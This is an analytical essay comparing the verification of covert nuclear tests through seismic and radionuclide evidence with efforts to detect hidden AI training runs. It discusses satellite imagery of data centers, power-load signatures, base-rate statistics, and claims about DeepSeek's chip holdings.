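Sykes wrote of a strong consensus among experts in four countries, including Norway, that the event was an earthquake. The Norwegians' own report, *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues, 1997), was more cautious. It estimated the magnitude at 3.5 and placed the event definitely offshore, but considered the P/S ratio inconclusive. The team did find a second tremor, of magnitude 2.6, from the same place about four hours later. Earthquakes commonly produce such aftershocks, but the team had hoped to find several and found only one.

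In November a panel of outside experts convened by the CIA concluded that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to Russia's work at the test site. But the panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or an explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). That caution was defensible given the seismic waves alone. But the question that mattered to the treaty was whether the event was nuclear, and the US government took more than two months to accept that it was not, though the location had implied this within days.

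Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, provided better evidence on depth. They reread all the available records, including those from Amderma, the closest station, in Russia. They concluded that the event could not have been shallower than 10 kilometers and was most likely 20 to 30 kilometers deep, but they could not determine the depth without both the P and S readings from Amderma. They also found no trace of the repeated pulses that the gas bubble from an underwater explosion produces.

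According to Sykes, US defense officials had previously called three other small events in the area suspicious or ambiguous, and closer study showed that all three were earthquakes. One, in January 1996, had a magnitude of only 2.4 and was more than 200 kilometers from the test site, but the *Washington Times* ran two stories suggesting it was a Russian test. Sykes suspected that the officials who leaked the stories wanted to discredit the treaty by making it look impossible to verify. He offered no direct evidence of this motive, though for years he had watched some of the same officials resist corrections to inflated estimates of Soviet tests.

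### A possible North Korean test in 2010

In May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia picked up unusual radioactive material in air that had passed over North Korea. Lars-Erik De Geer, a scientist at the Swedish Defense Research Agency, spent a year trying to explain it. He concluded that North Korea had probably carried out a small nuclear test around May 11.

De Geer's best evidence was barium-140, which a filter station on the Japanese island of Okinawa collected for a week. Barium is not a gas, so it should have stayed underground. But it forms when xenon-140 decays, and xenon-140 is a gas with a half-life of less than 14 seconds. De Geer argued that the xenon must have escaped almost at once, as it could from an explosion, and turned into barium in the air. A large reactor accident can also release barium, but the stations should then have detected radioactive iodine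 and other fission products, and they found none.

Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140, so the ratio of the two shows how long ago the barium formed. De Geer used this ratio to date the event to May 10 or 11 (UTC). The dating required a correction for how the detector counts rays that arrive together. Without it, the earliest possible time would have been more than three and a half days later.

The xenon measured in South Korea also suggested a recent explosion. The ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 was about 4, and because xenon-135 decays much faster, the ratio must have been about a hundred times higher a few days earlier. In a power reactor, the ratio would be below 1. But De Geer took these values from a South Korean politician who had made them public, and he had to estimate their margins of error himself.

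To fit all the measurements together, De Geer had to assume three separate releases of gas. To explain why a further form of xenon was missing, he also assumed that older xenon had contaminated the test chamber, perhaps from another test in the same place around April 15. He took as support a North Korean newspaper's announcement on May 12 that scientists had achieved nuclear fusion on that April holiday. He presented this scenario as hypothetical, meant only to show that a test could explain the data. Each extra assumption improved the fit but made the whole scenario less likely.

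Nobody had noticed a seismic signal, which limited how large any explosion could have been. De Geer estimated that a test of up to 50 tons could have escaped detection, or up to 200 tons if North Korea had partly muffled it by setting it off in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling.

Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) then searched the records of MDJ, an open station in northeastern China, for the five days that De Geer had proposed. They used the signals of known North Korean tests as templates and looked for smaller signals with the same pattern. They found none, and concluded that no explosion above about a ton, in firm contact with the surrounding rock, had taken place near the test site on those days. Richards told State of the Planet (2012), Columbia's environmental news site, that with a false alarm "you could start a war".

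Three years later, the seismologists Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen found a tiny event in records from Chinese stations that outsiders could not use. It occurred less than nine minutes into May 12 UTC, just after the period that Schaff and colleagues had searched. Zhang and Wen gave it a magnitude of 1.44 and placed it within a kilometer of North Korea's 2009 test. They concluded from its P/S ratio that it was a nuclear explosion with a yield of 2.9 tons, give or take 0.8.

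This supported De Geer on the date but fitted less well with the rest of his argument. He had estimated that the fission products from about one ton of explosive yield escaped at once, and he assumed that these were only 1 to 10 percent of the total. With a total yield of 2.9 tons, about a third would have escaped. His estimate was uncertain by a factor of about ten, so the mismatch did not rule out his scenario.

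The newspaper announcement also became weaker evidence. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) notes that the first report of it came more than seven hours before the event Zhang and Wen had found. A new look at satellite images of the test site was inconclusive. Lewis, in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), considered a test a reasonable hypothesis but rejected the claim, mainly because of the methods behind it.

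In 2017 Richards and his colleagues published a second analysis, this time with data from a temporary network of stations that a Canadian-led team had run in China near the North Korean border. Kim, Richards and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, first took 12 known earthquakes and 12 known explosions recorded at MDJ. They then looked for the formula that best separated the two groups:

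D = −4.33 + 14.43r₁ − 16.77r₂ − 12.04r₃ + 45.91r₄

Here r₁ to r₄ are the base-10 logarithms of the P/S ratio at 6, 7, 8 and 9 vibrations per second. A positive D means an explosion and a negative D means an earthquake. If the ratio were the same at all four frequencies, the dividing line would be about 1.4.

The formula classified all 24 events correctly, with a calculated error rate of 0.57 percent. Applied to the temporary network's records, it correctly classified the 2006 and 2009 nuclear tests and classified the event of May 12, 2010, as an earthquake. A simpler version of the formula gave the same answer when the team applied it to the measurements Zhang and Wen had published from their best station. The team also placed the event 4 to 10 kilometers from the 2009 test, rather than within one kilometer.

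Kim and colleagues were careful not to call this proof. They had built the formula from one station's records and applied it to records from other stations. When they tried it on a different set of temporary stations, it misclassified two of four explosions as earthquakes, which they blamed on poor recordings and doubts about what some of those events were. The same type of error would make a small nuclear test look like an earthquake. But the 2010 event also had a lower P/S ratio than four chemical explosions of similar size, so its small size alone does not explain the result. An explosion near the surface, or one placed off-center in a cavity, might still look different from the explosions they used.

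The tremor was most likely an earthquake. Even if it was an explosion, Zhang and Wen's precise yield deserves little confidence, since Kim and colleagues put the uncertainty for such a small explosion at perhaps a factor of five. But an earthquake does not explain the barium and xenon, and Kim and colleagues offered no other source for them. Some radionuclide specialists still think that only a nuclear explosion fits the measurements. If they are right, North Korea conducted a test so small or so unusual that seismologists missed or misread it.

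### Rumors from Iran and Pakistan

The earthquake that struck northern Iran on October 5, 2024, was much easier to identify. Its magnitude was about 4.5, so many stations recorded it. Tensions in the Middle East were high, and claims that Iran had tested a nuclear weapon appeared on social media within 17 minutes and on X ten minutes later, according to The Debrief's *Online conspiracies linked an Iranian earthquake to a secret atomic bomb test*.

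The tremor's size alone could not refute the rumor. North Korea's first nuclear test had a magnitude of about 4, so a real test could have produced a tremor like this one. In February 2025, four months after the rumor, researchers led by Johns Hopkins University published *The propagation of seismic waves, misinformation, and disinformation*. They used the seismic waves to work out how the ground had moved, and identified a reverse fault, on which one block of rock rides up over another. This is common in central Iran, where the crust is under compression. The researchers also found that many of the claims rested on misread seismic data, and suspected that some people had spread the story deliberately.

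The CTBTO had recorded two events in Iran that day, with magnitudes of 4.0 and 4.2, and said both were earthquakes. The treaty leaves formal judgments about suspicious events to governments, so a plain public statement from the organization was useful.

A rumor about Pakistan in May 2025 began without any instrument reading. During a brief conflict with India, social media users claimed that Indian forces had hit nuclear installations in the Kirana Hills. On May 13, a "confidential" Pakistani memo confirming a radiation leak began circulating on X. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, found inconsistencies and spelling mistakes that pointed to a forgery. The Indian website OpIndia had published an article about the memo and the speculation around it, according to Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake*.

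India's air force denied hitting the hills. The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025) reports an IAEA spokesperson's statement that, "based on information available to the IAEA", no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation. That information is limited, because the agency does not inspect Pakistan's military nuclear sites. Xenon detectors might also have missed a leak, because a damaged store of warheads would give off little or no fresh xenon without a chain reaction. Still, the only document supporting the claim of a leak was probably fake, so there was no good reason to believe it.

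### The accusation against China

In February 2026 the US government accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on June 22, 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at China's Lop Nor test site, 720 kilometers away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything else, according to Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Another official, Thomas DiNanno, said China had hidden the test by decoupling, a method of muffling an explosion's seismic signal. China denied the accusation, according to NDTV's *How a 2020 tremor through Central Asia unmasked China's nuclear secrets*.

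The event was tiny compared with the ten Chinese tests at the site between 1990 and 1996. Those tests had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), so even the smallest produced waves about 140 times as large as the event's.

The CTBTO said that its network had detected no event that day "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this. Civic IDEA's *U.S. Reveals New Details of Alleged Secret Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that the CTBTO also confirmed two small seismic events. It considered the data insufficient to determine their cause, according to Arise News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. These statements are compatible because a station can record a tremor that is too weak to classify. The CTBTO says its network can detect nuclear tests of about 500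 tons or more, so its failure to identify a test is not evidence against a much smaller or well-muffled one.

The magnitude gives only a vague idea of how large a test could have been. Kim and colleagues quote a formula for Novaya Zemlya:

magnitude = 4.25 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

For a magnitude of 2.75, this formula gives a yield of about 10 tons. If China had muffled the waves by a factor of 70, the yield would be about 3 kilotons, but Sykes treats that as an extreme case that requires a huge cavity in salt. With a factor of two, which he considers more realistic for hard rock at Novaya Zemlya, it would be about 25 tons. These figures are rough because the formula comes from explosions of at least a kiloton at a different site.

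Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no signs of a test in satellite images and judged the open evidence inconclusive, according to *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. A country that muffled a test would also try to hide the preparations, so the lack of visible signs is only weak evidence against the accusation.

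Independent analysts therefore could not confirm that the event was an explosion, let alone a nuclear one, but they could not rule it out either. Yeaw said he had examined additional data, and US intelligence agencies may well have evidence that outsiders lack. But these agencies initially identified the Kara Sea earthquake as a nuclear test, so their confidence cannot replace records that others can check.

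### No seismometers for computing

Access to seismic records is also incomplete. China and South Korea have some 100 seismic stations around the North Korean test site, but outside scientists struggle to get data from many of them. The US State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to Chinese seismic sensors, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. Still, researchers outside government had enough data to dispute the US account in 1997 and to find a low P/S ratio in an event that others had called a North Korean test.

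There appears to be no comparable public record for computing. A training run causes no tremor and releases no gas that a station in another country could detect. It uses a lot of electricity, but the meter readings belong to the utility and the data center's operator. Outsiders can get satellite images, and Epoch AI can estimate a data center's power from them, but the images show the equipment and not the work it is doing.

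A power record would also be hard to interpret without examples. Kim and colleagues could classify an unknown tremor because they had 24 known events to compare it with. An outsider trying to recognize training from electricity use would need power records from known training runs and from data centers running finished models for users. Operators have such records but rarely have a reason to publish them.

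Seismologists could also search old recordings. Zhang and Wen found a tremor almost five years after it happened, because stations had recorded continuously and someone had kept the data. An outsider who first suspected a training run after it ended could find old satellite images of the building, but would need the operator's or the utility's logs to learn how much power its computers had drawn each week.

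## From a data center to a hidden training run

Anyone who says that a data center hides a training run is making four claims: that the building is a data center, that it holds AI chips, that the chips are training a model and not just running finished ones for users, and that the training is undeclared or forbidden. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an analyst can be certain that a building is a data center without knowing whether any training happens there.

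Doubts about the four claims also accumulate. An analyst might be 90 percent sure that a building is a data center and, if it is, 80 percent sure that it holds AI chips. The analyst might then see a 50 percent chance that the chips are training a model and, if they are, a 50 percent chance that the training breaks a rule. The whole accusation would have an 18 percent chance of being true, even though each step was at least 50 percent likely.

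### Recognizing a data center

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The most useful is cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, most of them diesel, stand in rows beside the building and may have visible exhaust stacks. A substation connects the site to the grid, and in the United States it usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a building of the right size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

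Some data centers lack one or more of these features. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. Chinese operators often put the substation inside a building, as do some operators in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio is in weatherproof tents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A substation beside a large hall may also belong to a neighbor. An analyst who required all three features would miss real data centers, but accepting any single feature would bring in many factories.

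Epoch usually has a lead when it searches for a data center. After reading a news report that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked through images of the county and found large buildings on freshly cleared land. They then matched the buildings to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. The hardest part was narrowing the search to one county and one company, and they could do that from the news report.

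Other researchers use images mainly to check addresses. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) took locations from commercial records and checked that each matched a building that could reasonably be a very large data center. This catches bad addresses but is a lenient test. The mill at Al-Hasakah would have passed a similar one, since it could reasonably have been a centrifuge plant. The study warns that the images may be out of date and that an address may lead to the wrong building on a campus.

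Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from an estimated 15 percent in November 2025. The database is incomplete partly because Epoch mostly looks for the largest sites, covers the United States better than other countries, and leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. Epoch also acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. A data center's absence from the database is therefore very weak evidence that its owner is hiding it.

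Sales figures offer another way to estimate how many chips are missing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce limits on AI computing, reports that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in Chinese hands, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous in that nobody is likely to have gathered all the missing chips in one place. But it doesn't cover a well-known company that puts some of its own chips, already counted as its property, in a secret building.

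### How much satellite images can do

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing behind AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. Their reason was that the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption are hard to extract from images. The federation replied in 2026 that images can't show chips but are valuable for checking construction, identifying visible equipment and making broad estimates of capacity.

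The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since Heim and Pilz were writing about computing power and the federation mainly about buildings. Epoch has since answered part of the objection about power by estimating maximum power from cooling equipment. The objection about chips remains as strong as before, as Epoch's large revision for the Huawei site in Wuhu showed. The federation also thinks analysts may be unable to find even very large data centers without a location to start from, because the buildings can be too generic to recognize.

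A test by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer seems more encouraging. In 2025 he published a classifier, a program that sorts sites into data centers and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Cooling equipment probably explains much of the difference. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100 chips and can fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, with a row of cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building stands out. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-meter container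 with ordinary air conditioning. This reasoning works less well for large data centers without towers. Most of the visible cooling at the Stargate site in Abilene consists of air-cooled chillers, and the sheer number of them makes the site recognizable.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites Clymer's sample contained, and the value of a perfect score depends on that number. If there were ten, a classifier that recognizes 74 percent of large data centers would have about a 5 percent chance of getting them all right. If there were a hundred, a classifier would have to recognize 97 percent of large data centers to have the same chance. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on this one analysis.

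They also give no false-alarm rate, which is a more serious gap. A program that labeled every building a data center would find all the large ones too. Clymer's program missed four data centers, so it doesn't label everything as one, but that doesn't show how many factories it would flag. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, it would produce about 5,900 false alarms. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, though they thought this was probably an undercount. An analyst could reduce the false alarms by first discarding small buildings, but would still need to know the false-alarm rate among the large ones.

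Clymer's result and the federation's doubt can both be right, because recognizing a data center in an image somebody has already selected is much easier than finding one among millions of buildings.

### Mines, smelters and other steady loads

Cryptocurrency mines are probably the closest lookalikes. They too are large halls of computers that run day and night, with a substation and a lot of cooling. But Bitcoin-mining machines use chips designed for a single calculation and can't train an AI model. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That is an average of 75 megawatts each, well above the size at which Clymer's classifier recognized every data center. A mine in Rockdale, Texas, uses 700 megawatts, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

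In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a company that sells heat images taken from space, released an image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale. The headline referred to the "true operational activity inside major U.S. data centre", and SatVu explained only in the text below that the data center belonged to a Bitcoin mining company. A heat image can show that machines are running, which an ordinary photograph usually can't. But AI chips and mining machines both turn their electricity into heat, so an analyst can't tell them apart by temperature.

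Backup generators might help a little. A mine that loses power loses only some income, so its owner has less reason to pay for generators than a company whose customers expect uninterrupted service. But operators of the largest AI sites are also installing less backup power, so this sign is less useful than it was.

Analysts with electricity records would face a similar problem. AI chips in constant use draw nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most shops and offices use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cold-storage warehouses also draw steady power. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, measured this steadiness by the load factor, a building's average power divided by its peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, and Parshall proposed flagging large buildings above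 0.9 for a visit.

The number of visits this would require is uncertain. In one set of real meter readings, 6 of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts were above the limit. In a computer model of the American building stock, only about 7.5 of 492,000 were. If the rate from the real meters held for all 492,000 buildings, the test would flag about 3,700, roughly 500 times the model's figure. The metered buildings were not a representative sample, and a model may well leave out unusual buildings, so the true number could be anywhere between the two. An inspectorate could cope with either number, but an outsider who published the name of a flagged building would be taking very different risks in the two cases.

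An owner may also deliberately make a training site look like something else. Parshall considers a training run of 10²⁷ operations spread over two years, which would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. The owner could connect the chips behind the meter of an industrial plant that uses at least five times as much power. About fifty American sites are big enough, including refineries, steel mills and chemical plants. The owner could also divide a run among hundreds of small sites that exchange results from time to time. The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 chips and uses about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 households.

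Utilities have found hidden loads of that size. In British Columbia, some 4,000 illegal cannabis farms were stealing power at the peak, each using an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the electricity it sent down its lines with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and it eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Independent analysts don't have these measurements, and even a utility couldn't detect the load if the owner generated all the power on site. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

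### What the computers are

Epoch's three features distinguish data centers from warehouses and factories, but they don't distinguish AI data centers from those that store files or run websites. A lot of cooling for a building's floor area suggests AI chips, which draw more power than ordinary servers in the same space. The Federation of American Scientists points out that in images taken before the roof is built, the foundations sometimes show where rows of computer racks will go. This might let an analyst estimate the number of racks, but not determine what the owner later put in them.

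Some researchers have tried to identify AI data centers statistically. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trained a program on facilities with public evidence of AI hardware or AI work, then used it to rank other data centers by their recorded infrastructure. The study treats these others as unlabeled rather than as ordinary data centers, because most owners haven't disclosed what they have. It calls the result an "evidence-enrichment screen", meaning that AI sites should be more common among the selected facilities than among data centers in general.

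The study counts a site as AI-oriented if there is public evidence of AI there or if its infrastructure resembles that of sites with such evidence. This is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but an analyst who later cites the label as proof that a building holds AI chips may be relying only on the resemblance.

Figures in H100-equivalents can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 199,000 H100-equivalents and four kinds of Google AI chip at that site. Epoch inferred both the total and the chip types, which is reasonable for a site that belongs to Google. If an analyst did the same for a building with an unknown owner, they would be assuming that it held AI chips, so the resulting figure could not be evidence that it did.

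Better evidence comes from people who handled the equipment. A company's filing may state the number of processors, as SpaceX's did for Colossus 2. Suppliers of specialized components may name a customer in their publicity or keep records they would show an inspector, a source that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends. Governments can also track chips through customs data. Outsiders can get some of this evidence, but an owner who wanted to hide the chips would probably buy them through intermediaries, and a purchase record shows where a chip went first, not where it is now.

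### Training or serving users

An AI data center may have more than one purpose. Epoch AI defines one as a site with specialized AI hardware that users may use to experiment on, train and deploy models. A company can train a model there in the spring and serve customers from the same chips in the summer, or do both at once in different halls.

Outsiders often don't know who is using a data center's chips, let alone for what kind of work. Epoch's page on Omaha names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative", even though the site's owner is known. AI developers rent a lot of capacity from cloud companies, and the arrangement for a particular building is often secret.

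A data center's capacity at least limits how much training it could have done. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using the energy that reaches a data center to estimate how many arithmetic operations it performs. One H100 can perform up to about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision Parshall uses. If 10,000 of them ran at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An analyst could therefore reject a claim that such a site had trained a model with 10²⁷ operations in three months. But the calculation can't confirm a claim about training, because the same operations could have been used to answer customers' questions.

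The best physical clue to a hidden training run is probably the pattern of its power use over time. In large training runs, thousands of chips each work through some data and then exchange results before any of them can continue, so their power use repeatedly changes together. When chips serve users, their power use is less synchronized because requests arrive at different times. Kimpson and colleagues found that training and serving users can be told apart at a facility's own meter. Parshall, who cites their work, reports being able to do so farther up the grid.

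Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, looked for this rhythm in a single run spread across several data centers. Their method takes readings every second from the substations that supply the sites and calculates how much of the fluctuation the substations share. If all N substations fluctuate by the same amount and each pair has the same correlation ρ, the index is:

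index = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With three substations, the index is 1/3 if their fluctuations are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. The method raises an alarm when the index stays high for long enough. In a simulated grid with three AI data centers, it separated synchronized periods from normal ones much better than chance. Some false alarms are unavoidable, since cooling cycles and shared patterns of demand also make separate sites fluctuate together. The index would be no use for a run at one data center with one substation, because it would always equal 1.

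Chaudhary and colleagues designed their method to help grid operators keep enough power in reserve, not to detect hidden training. A developer who knew about the method could more easily defeat it by using batteries or dummy calculations to smooth the load. The rhythm of the load may also be less distinctive for some newer kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they would for customers.

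None of this data is open to the public. A satellite photographs a site only as it passes over, so its images can't show a pattern that repeats every few seconds. The Federation of American Scientists found that little changes outside a data center once it is complete, and that cars in the parking lot show only that staff are probably there. The chips exchange data over the site's internal network. The traffic that leaves the building is modest and irregular, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that an owner can hide it among ordinary traffic or disconnect the training network altogether.

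### Lawful uses and ordinary secrecy

Even proof of training would not establish that anyone had broken a rule. Nuclear violations are often easier to establish once a facility has been identified. A centrifuge hall has few lawful uses, mainly making reactor fuel, and most countries have agreements with the IAEA that require them to declare such a plant. When the agency called Kangson an "undeclared enrichment facility", it could compare the photographs with what North Korea had told it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that the agency routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states report and to plan inspections.

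A large data center may run a search engine, a bank's accounts, a weather model or a chatbot, and training a new model is a normal business activity. No worldwide list of declared training runs exists to compare with an image. An outsider who calls a run "undeclared" has to say which authority the developer should have told and how they know the developer didn't, since the developer may have reported the run to a regulator that keeps such reports confidential.

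The agreements that would forbid large runs are still proposals, and they differ widely. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would prohibit training above a set total amount of computing: 10²⁴ operations in one, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier calculation would pass 10²⁴ operations in about three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. The same run could therefore be far over the limit in one agreement and well under it in another.

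Secrecy is also normal in the data center business. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, explains in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that there is no public list of planned data centers, and that developers hide behind obscure holding companies for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. Companies do this for ordinary commercial reasons, such as keeping land prices down and hiding their plans from competitors. A shell company, a nondisclosure agreement or an unnamed tenant is therefore weak evidence of a hidden training run, much as a fence around a North Korean factory is weak evidence of nuclear work.

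A training run can also be hidden inside a declared data center. Parshall distinguishes the completeness of a declaration, meaning that it includes all the chips, from its correctness, meaning that the chips do what the owner has said. Satellite images may help check completeness by showing a data center missing from the list. They are nearly useless for checking correctness, because a data center looks the same from above whatever it is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that says it spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. Outsiders would find this suspicious because of what they know about the company and about weather models, and no image of the building would make it more or less so.

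### One forbidden run among a thousand data centers

Because nearly all large data centers are not hiding forbidden training, even a good test for it would mostly flag sites where there is none. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that exactly one of 1,000 data centers hides a forbidden run, and that a test catches 95 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other sites. The test would probably flag the site with the hidden run, but it would also flag about 50 others.

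The test would flag about 50 of the 999 innocent data centers, and it would probably flag the guilty one too. The chance that any particular flagged site is the guilty one is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 999 × 0.05) = 0.019, or 1.9 percent

If an analyst truthfully reported that a test with "95 percent accuracy" had flagged a building, most readers would wrongly conclude that the flag was 95 percent likely to be correct.

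If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will clear most of the 50. A third such test will clear nearly all that remain.

| Tests a site has failed | Innocent sites still flagged, on average | Chance that the guilty site is still flagged | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 95% | 1.9% |
| Two | 2.5 | 90% | 27% |
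| Three | 0.12 | 86% | 87% |

Each positive test multiplies the odds by 19, which is 95 percent divided by 5 percent. An analyst who waits for all three tests to agree can be more certain of a finding, but has a 14 percent chance of missing the site with the hidden training run.

The result also depends heavily on the starting odds, which nobody knows for hidden training runs. If one data center in 100 hid a forbidden run, a data center flagged once would have a 16 percent chance of being guilty. If none did, every flag would be false, however many tests agreed. A reliable tip can help more than a better test. If an analyst had good reason to think that the guilty site was one of ten in a particular region, one flag on a site there would raise its chance of guilt from 10 to 68 percent. But the tip has to deserve that trust, and the exiles' allegation about Lavizan-3 would not have.

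A real test may be much weaker than the invented one. Suppose it flagged only half of the guilty sites and a fifth of the innocent ones. One flag would then multiply the odds by only 2.5, which would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 400. Flags from five independent tests of this kind would raise the original chance to about 9 percent.

Whether the tests are independent matters as much as how many there are. Suppose an analyst measures a data center's cooling equipment in a January image, finds far more than the owner's stated business requires, and flags the site. A colleague then measures the same equipment in a June image and gets the same answer. The second measurement guards against a miscount or a misleading shadow, but it would not clear most of the 50 innocent sites on the list, because they would still have excess cooling in June. Their owners may have bought spare units,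 or installed equipment early for the next generation of chips, as xAI probably did at Colossus 2.

The second measurement will therefore flag nearly all the same sites. If it clears only 5 of the 50 innocent ones, a site flagged by both measurements has about a 2 percent chance of being guilty. An analyst who multiplied the odds by 19 a second time would get 27 percent, which is more than ten times too high. Similarly, if two research groups buy different images but use the same cooling model, both will be wrong when the model misclassifies one type of equipment as another, as Epoch's did at Fairwater.

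It is easy to overestimate how independent different kinds of evidence are. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity records as independent channels, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. This is a good reason to use both to find a disguised site, since the owner would have to hide both the building's purpose and its power use. But the two channels can still raise false alarms for the same reason. A large Bitcoin mine has a lot of cooling because it uses a lot of electricity, so it will look suspicious in both the images and the records. A delivery record showing that the hall contains mining machines would clear it, but a sharper image or a more accurate meter would not.

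## Claims already made about hidden AI computing

Most public accusations of hidden AI computing since 2025 have concerned chips rather than buildings. The dispute over the Chinese developer DeepSeek is about which Nvidia chips it used, how many it has, and whether it got them lawfully, not whether it trains AI models. The accusers have relied on interviews, unnamed officials, planning documents and loan papers. In November 2026 a researcher added evidence from the finished models.

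### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, the head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s". He added that DeepSeek could not talk about them because of American export controls, according to Fortune (2025). Elon Musk replied "Obviously" on X but offered no evidence, so his reply didn't give the claim a second source.

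Both men had a stake in the matter. Musk's company xAI competes with DeepSeek. Newsio (2025) reports that Scale AI supplied training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta, and that Wang described the competition with China as an "AI war". A secret stock of chips would have made DeepSeek's success less embarrassing for Wang's customers. But someone in Wang's position hears a lot about who is buying chips.

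DeepSeek itself said it had trained its V3 model on far fewer chips, 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Its paper on the model, which Gregory Allen cites in testimony to a House committee, reported 2,788,000 chip-hours of training, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That training would have taken 2,048 chips about 57 days. If 50,000 chips had worked as efficiently, they would have finished in 56 hours. The existence of V3 was therefore no evidence that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips.

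On January 31 the research firm SemiAnalysis published its own estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The firm believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100". Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 and two versions that Nvidia made to comply with export rules. The H800 computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The H20 computes much more slowly, and it was the only one of the three that Chinese developers could still buy legally.

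The firm thought DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's peak speed. If the other 30,000 chips were all H20s, the total would be about 24,500 H100-equivalents, about half of what Wang's statement implied. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading, research, serving users and training.

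Wang may have heard a version of this estimate and changed "Hopper" to "H100". SemiAnalysis had been writing about DeepSeek for months, and two independent estimates would be unlikely to produce the same round number. If so, the figure came from a single source, a firm that sells research on the chip industry and presented the number as a belief.

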